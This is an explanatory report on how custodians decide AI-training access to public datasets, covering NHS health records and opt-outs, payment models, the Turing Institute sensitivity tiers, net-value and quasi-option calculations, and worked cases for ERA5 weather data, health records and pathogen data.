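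UK ministers and officials have called Foresight's training records anonymised or de-identified. medConfidential points out that the records keep the dates women gave birth, the same kind of detail that identified patients in Australia's published billing records. Under the ICO's guidance, pseudonymised data are still personal data, so removing names didn't exempt NHS England from purpose limitation.

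In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying the people in them. The ruling may help a developer who receives a narrow extract, but is less likely to help one who sees dated histories for a whole country's population.

### Opt-outs and what they measure

People in England can object to research use of their records, but the opt-outs don't cover everything. They can tell their GP practice not to share their record, or register a national opt-out, which mainly covers information that could identify them. medConfidential says the Covid collection left out people who had opted out through their GP, but the national opt-out did not apply because of the pandemic. So the records of someone who had registered only the national opt-out could have been in Foresight's training data.

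Opt-outs rise when a data project becomes controversial. In 2021, a scheme to collect GP data pushed the national opt-out rate above 5%, or about 2.9 million people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*, reports figures from a minister's letter. About 20,000 people opted out in 2023 when the NHS announced a data platform run by the US company Palantir, and about 60,000 more did so over four months in 2026. The minister attributed the recent rise to media interest in Palantir.

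The 60,000 are only 0.1% of the population, and Palantir's platform has a different purpose from a research TRE. But a patient who opts out over distrust of one company may also be withdrawing from unrelated research, because the national opt-out doesn't let them choose between projects. By contrast, UK Biobank's participants had chosen to take part, and few withdrew in the month after its platform closed.

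Opt-outs also affect what a model learns. If a share *q* of a group opts out, the disease rate in the remaining records differs from the true rate by

error = *q* × (*r*ₛ − *r*ₒ)

where *r*ₛ is the rate among those who stay and *r*ₒ the rate among those who opt out. Suppose the rates are 6% and 10%. With 5% of people opted out, the records understate the disease by only 0.2 percentage points. If half of a small minority group has opted out, they understate it by 2 points for that group. A national average can therefore look fine while the data become unreliable for the people who trust the system least.

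Most patients who haven't opted out have not thought about AI training, so their silence is poor evidence of support. Surveys provide a little more evidence. In a 2016 Ipsos MORI survey for the Wellcome Trust, 61% of people in Britain said they would rather companies had access to health data than lose the benefits of research, while 25% would rather forgo the research. That was before the public knew much about generative AI. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports that the public already uses AI for health advice but is anxious and divided about how far its use should go.

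Asking 57 million people about every project would be impractical. A custodian could instead announce each model before training starts, explain its purpose in plain language and leave enough time for people to opt out. medConfidential wants patients to see every use of their data in the NHS App. That would make opt-outs more meaningful, though more people might opt out.

### Which companies may apply

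Companies build many of the medical tools that hospitals use, so a ban on commercial training could keep a useful model out of hospitals. The EU regulation lets companies apply for the same permits as universities, and British law recognises that scientific research can be commercial. But an older data sharing agreement may allow less than the law does. When the Advisory Group for Data reviewed the eight Covid projects, it warned that a commercial element in one prediction model might be incompatible with the data sharing agreement.

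A custodian carries much of the legal risk when it gives a company access to its data. The Royal Free hospital trust in London supplied records to DeepMind, and the ICO ruled that the trust had broken data protection law, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. The ICO's *Royal Free* states that the trust had to complete a privacy assessment and commission an audit. The case concerned the testing of a medical app rather than model training, but a custodian that approved unlawful training could expect similar treatment.

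Exclusive access is harder to justify than commercial access. If only one company can train on a country's cancer records, nobody can compare its model with a competitor's, and the company can charge the health service what it likes. Under NHS policy since 2019, organisations should not grant exclusive rights to raw data. The EU's Data Governance Act also generally bans exclusive deals over protected public-sector data, with exceptions of up to 12 months for services in the general interest.

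A company could still have exclusive access in practice if it were the only one with the computing power or staff to use the TRE. The custodian can reduce that advantage by publishing its data descriptions and preparation code. The custodian could also let a developer keep sole rights to its own model for a few years, as an incentive to invest, while other developers train on the same records.

### Payment, shares or free use

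Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* compares government support for AI to earlier support for oil, tobacco and coal, and warns that public money can build an industry before anyone holds it to account. Access to public records could have the same effect. If those records make a private model valuable, there is a good case for giving the public some of that value, though it matters how this is done.

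The simplest method is a fee. A £10 million fee shared among 57 million people would come to about 18p each, so it makes more sense to spend the money on better data or care. Under the EU regulation, fees must reflect the cost of providing access. A custodian that charges much more can earn more from a successful company, but it shuts out small developers. A custodian that depends on the income may also approve projects it should refuse.

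Taking shares in a developer gives the public a stake in its success, though most start-ups fail. Several English hospital trusts took shares in Sensyne Health, which wanted to use their anonymised patient data to develop medicines and software. The company listed on the stock market in 2018, ran short of money in late 2021 and delisted in 2022, after its shares had lost nearly all their value. A custodian that owns shares also has a conflict of interest, because suspending the developer for a breach would reduce the value of its investment.

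Free use of the finished model suits a health service that expects to be a customer. Suppose a heart failure model has a 20% chance of working well enough for hospitals, and the NHS would then pay £2 million a year for it over five years. Free use has an expected value of

0.2 × £2 million × 5 = £2 million

A 2% stake in the company, with the same chance that it becomes worth £50 million, has an expected value of only £200,000. Different assumptions could reverse the order. Someone would also have to run the "free" model and check that it stays accurate. The contract would need to cover updates and support, or the NHS could receive a model that is out of date within two years.

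UK Biobank already does something close to this by requiring researchers to return a model's parameters for others to use. For a national health dataset, cost-based fees combined with free use by the public health service seem the best starting point. Small companies could afford to apply, patients would benefit if the model worked, and the custodian could still switch off a dangerous model because it would have no shares to lose money on.

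## Choosing a route for a given dataset

A custodian with legal authority to allow training still has to choose between open release, tiered licensing, a trusted research environment (TRE) and a secure enclave. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has published a procedure for part of this decision.

### The Turing Institute's five tiers

*Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins et al., 2019) sorts research into five tiers according to what could happen if the information got out. It classifies each "work package", meaning the datasets, the planned analysis and the expected results together. The same data can be harmless in one project and sensitive in another. For example, public social media posts become sensitive once a researcher uses them to work out who has an undiagnosed neurological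 condition.

The people classifying a project consider whether it will use or produce information about identifiable living people. If someone has removed the identifying details, they judge how sure they can be that nobody could restore them. They also consider whether disclosure could threaten a person's safety, how serious the commercial, legal, political or security consequences would be, and who might try to steal the data.

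| Tier | Information about people | Other information | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Public or ready to publish | None |
| 1 | Anonymised, with absolute confidence | Meant for later publication | Rivals who publish first |
| 2 | Pseudonymised or synthetic, with strong confidence | Confidential, but disclosure would do little damage | Researchers who cut corners, and mistaken confidence |
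| 3 | Identifiable, or with only weak confidence | Commercially, legally, politically or militarily sensitive | Activists, competent hackers and most criminals |
| 4 | Disclosure could seriously endanger someone | A likely target for states or organised crime | The same attackers, possibly inside the project team |

The lead researcher and a representative of the data provider answer the questions separately, as does an independent referee from Tier 2 upwards. If they can't agree and the project goes ahead anyway, the highest tier that anyone proposed applies. The data start in a Tier 3 environment while these people decide, unless someone suspects Tier 4, in which case they should reconsider the whole project.

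Tier 0 corresponds roughly to open release, and Tiers 2 and 3 to a TRE. At Tier 2, researchers can't reach the internet or copy and paste to their own machines, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Sensitivity tiers*. At Tier 3, they can install only an agreed set of software packages. Tier 4 would need something like a secure enclave, but the institute turns such projects away, according to its *Project classification*. The scheme therefore offers no tested design for the most sensitive data.

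The University of Sheffield's population health division, whose policy draws on these tiers, considers true anonymity "practically impossible" for rich data about participants. If so, detailed health records can never reach Tier 1, even with the names carefully removed.

### What the tiers leave out

The scheme covers trained models. Arenas and colleagues treat a neural network that leaves its environment as a new work package, which needs expert review and the data provider's agreement. But their questions are about disclosure, and a model can be dangerous without disclosing anything. Someone classifying laboratory measurements of a virus could put them in a high tier on national security grounds, but only if they already knew what a model might learn from the data.

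The University of Toronto's *Data classification decision tool for research* handles this better because it lists biosecurity and confirmed dual-use potential as reasons for its Level 4 classification. A custodian using the Turing tiers could also ask whether a model trained on the data could help someone cause serious harm, even if no record leaked.

The tiers also don't measure benefits. The Alan Turing Institute's *Before using the Data Safe Haven* leaves each organisation to balance the value of the work against the risk of disclosure. The people who assign tiers also don't have to consider whether they could reverse the decision, although this depends heavily on the route.

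Arenas and colleagues warn custodians against responding to these gaps by always choosing the highest tier, because excessive security slows research and tempts well-meaning researchers to copy data to their own devices. A stricter route can therefore be less safe than a looser one that researchers follow.

### Comparing the net value of each route

A simple calculation brings in the benefits. For each route,

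net value = (share of benefit preserved × benefit) − (probability of harm × size of harm) − running cost

The benefit is the value of training with unrestricted access, and the share is the fraction of that value that remains under the route's restrictions. Refusing access has a net value of zero, so a route is worth using only if its net value is positive. The custodian should first rule out any route that the law or participants' consent forbids, however large the benefit.

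| Input | Where the number comes from | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | An ablation trial, plus a judgement of what better predictions are worth | The gain is measured, its value partly guessed |
| Share preserved | The same trial under each route's restrictions, plus interviews with developers | Measured for one model, guessed for developers who never apply |
| Probability of harm | Attacks on trial models, and past incidents | A rough estimate for health records, mostly a guess for pathogen data |
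| Size of harm | Compensation, opt-outs and the cost of past disasters | Partly countable, but a guess for rare disasters |
| Running cost | Quotes for staff, computing and security | Fairly reliable |

Even a good record is weak evidence that the probability of harm is low. If the risk were the same every year and every case came to light, UK Biobank's 14 years without a known case of unwanted identification would still be compatible with an annual risk of up to 19%, at the 95% confidence level. Loss of trust can be partly measured, for example by the 60,000 extra opt-outs that Stanciuc reported, but nobody knows how much harm each one does.

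When an input is a guess, the custodian can work out how large it would have to be to change the decision. People who disagree about the size of a harm may still agree that it is well above or well below that threshold.

### The value of keeping a choice open

The formula treats the choice as final, but a custodian can start with a restrictive route and open up access later, though it can't do the reverse. Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed a similar problem, whether to develop wild land, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Someone who preserves a forest can learn more about what it is worth and still clear it next year, but clearing it can't be undone. The extra value of waiting to learn more is called quasi-option value.

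An invented example shows how it works for data. Suppose open release yields a benefit of 10 a year for two years, with a 20% chance that the data prove harmful, at a cost of 100. Its expected value is

10 + 10 − 0.2 × 100 = 0

Alternatively, the custodian keeps the data in a secure enclave for the first year, which preserves 60% of the benefit, and tests them. There is an 80% chance that the tests are clean, in which case it releases the data for the second year. Otherwise the data stay in the enclave. The expected value is

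6 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 15.2

If the harm is *H* instead of 100, open release is worth 20 − 0.2*H*, which is more than 15.2 only when *H* is below 24.

Only 3.2 of the 15.2 is quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the term as the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment, which here is keeping the data in the enclave for both years, worth 12. Finance has a related measure called option value. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value captures only the value of learning once the asset has been preserved.

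The example assumes that the enclave costs nothing to run, that no harm can occur inside it and that the tests settle the question. The last assumption matters most. If the tests wrongly clear a share *m* of harmful datasets, the value of waiting falls to

15.2 − 19.2*m*

If *m* exceeds one in six, the custodian would do better to keep the data in the enclave permanently. A single clean result should therefore not count as proof.

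Waiting has no value if the custodian learns nothing in the meantime. It can itself cause irreversible harm, since later access can't undo the harm to patients whom a model would have helped this year. The OECD makes the same point about climate policy, where delay may avoid wasted spending but allows warming to continue.

Little evidence shows how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions about what the forest was worth mattered considerably more. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more came to over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. Neither study gives an estimate for data, but the Costa Rican result is a reason to work on the benefit and harm figures first.

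### A weather archive

ERA5 is a global record of the weather from 1940 to the present, produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation. It is the default training data for most of the world's leading AI weather models, according to ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution*. Huawei, Nvidia and Google DeepMind have trained forecasting models on it.

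Open release is clearly the best route. The benefit is large, and a TRE would reduce it by excluding developers who train on their own machines. The archive describes air and oceans rather than people, and it is hard to see how a model trained on it could help someone cause a disaster. The main cost is delivery. ECMWF's products are now openly licensed, but the centre may still charge for supplying some of them, as its *Open Data Roadmap* sets out.

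In October 2026 ECMWF also opened part of its most detailed forecast data, at 9 km resolution. *9 km free and open data offers a step change* (Snell, 2026) reports that the free version arrives two hours late and that customers who need the data immediately can still buy it. The delay protects the network rather than any secret, but it is a useful model for sensitive data that quickly loses its value to an attacker, because most developers training a model can wait.

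Live readings tied to exact places could justify a different route. In May 2026, China's security ministry warned about small weather devices that automatically send readings and geographic information abroad (MLex, *China warns illegal weather-data transfers abroad threaten national security*, 2026). In an earlier campaign, the ministry investigated over 3,000 foreign-linked stations (Zhuang, *Beijing's top spy agency cracks down on illegal foreign weather stations*).

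The concern is plausible for a station beside a military airfield, but much less so for a global archive going back decades. If a weather service wanted to add live readings from military sites, it could put those readings in a TRE or delay their release, and leave the rest open. Restricting ERA5 now would achieve little because so many developers already have copies.

### National health records

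Detailed health records would be at least Tier 3 under the Turing scheme. The figures below are invented and are in millions of pounds a year. They assume a benefit of 100, and a harm of 500 if a serious breach occurs.

| Route | Share of benefit preserved | Probability of harm | Running cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 100% | 90% | 0 | −350 |
| Tiered licensing | 90% | 20% | 2 | −12 |
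| TRE | 65% | 3% | 15 | 35 |
| Secure enclave | 45% | 2% | 25 | 10 |

A TRE is the best option on these figures. The enclave adds little protection because most of the remaining risk comes from approved users and what they take out. Its restrictions also remove much of the benefit. Licensing would be better than the TRE only if a breach cost less than about £224 million.

The result also depends on whether the TRE can train useful models. If it preserved less than 30% of the benefit, its net value would be negative, so refusal would be better. That could happen with medical scans if the TRE had no suitable processors. The custodian could then borrow part of a supercomputer, or license a narrow set of scans to a few teams if the volunteers had agreed to it.

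A secure enclave would suit other cases, such as when a TRE runs on machines whose operator the custodian doesn't trust. Records that could get someone killed, such as the new address of a person fleeing a violent partner, should be kept in an enclave or left out of the training data. Open release would be reasonable only for summary tables and low-fidelity synthetic records.

People may also dispute the benefit, as medConfidential did with Foresight. A custodian can answer that kind of criticism with an ablation inside the TRE, and should do so before paying for a large training run.

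The custodian has to do a separate calculation for the trained model. Hosting the model first has the same advantage as the enclave in the two-year example, because the custodian can still export it later.

### Functional pathogen data

Measurements of how mutations change a dangerous virus would fall into the upper Biosecurity Data Levels. The probability that a model trained on them contributes to a pandemic may be tiny, but the harm would be enormous. Suppose that restricting the data costs £50 million a year in lost research, and that a pandemic costs £10 trillion. Restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the annual probability of a pandemic by more than

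£50 million / £10 trillion = 1 in 200,000

No experiment can measure a probability that small. The restriction could also slow vaccine research, and it would do net harm if that raised the expected cost of pandemics by even slightly more than the restriction saved. The custodian has to judge whether the data help attackers more than defenders. An ablation on hazardous and protective tasks can inform that judgement but cannot settle it.

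A TRE that doesn't allow weights to be exported is a sensible first choice for these data, with a secure enclave for the most dangerous. Vetted users could query a hosted model. Vetting is important because, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* explains, a biological model can't detect a user's intent or refuse a request. Such a service would be expensive, since it needs both tight security and a lot of computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply, with usage fees covering its later costs.

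The data would move to open release if the virus caused an outbreak, ideally under a trigger set in advance, or if equivalent measurements were published elsewhere.

If new evidence showed that models could learn the same dangerous skills from virus genomes alone, the state would have to decide whether to relax the controls on functional data or extend them to a much larger body of genome data, which would hinder research much more.

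### Open by default or restricted by default

The best argument for making openness the default is that nobody can predict a dataset's most valuable uses. ERA5 began as a tool for understanding the climate, according to ECMWF's *Introducing the Anemoi training-ready version of ERA5*, and only later became training data for forecasting models. An access committee can judge only the projects people propose, which leaves out those that nobody thought of and those that small teams abandoned because the forms took too long.

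The first reason to restrict access is that nobody can undo an open release, and the danger can grow afterwards. Better linkage methods may identify people in an old dataset, and a more capable model may learn something harmful from measurements that were useless to earlier models. The people harmed may have no say in the release and may not benefit from it. Bloomfield and colleagues add that rules designed in advance are likely to be better than rules that governments improvise after a disaster.

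In terms of the formula, supporters of openness think the benefit is larger than any trial can show and that restrictions preserve only a small share of it. Supporters of restriction think the probability of harm will rise over time and that the worst cases are much worse than past incidents suggest. The two sides disagree less about running costs.

They also disagree about the value of waiting. Supporters of restriction can say that a closed dataset can always be opened later. Their opponents can reply that officials rarely get blamed for keeping data closed, so the release may never happen. In the two-year example, if the custodian has only a probability *r* of actually releasing the data after clean tests, waiting is worth

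12 + 3.2*r*

If *r* is zero, the quasi-option value disappears, and the public has permanently lost 40% of the benefit from data that were probably harmless.

For most data about the physical world, the plausible harms are small, so whoever wants a restriction should bear the burden of proof. For detailed records about people and functional data on dangerous viruses, whoever wants open release should bear it. A custodian that restricts such data should publish the date of its next review and the test results that would lead it to loosen the controls. An outside body should be able to ask why it has not done so.
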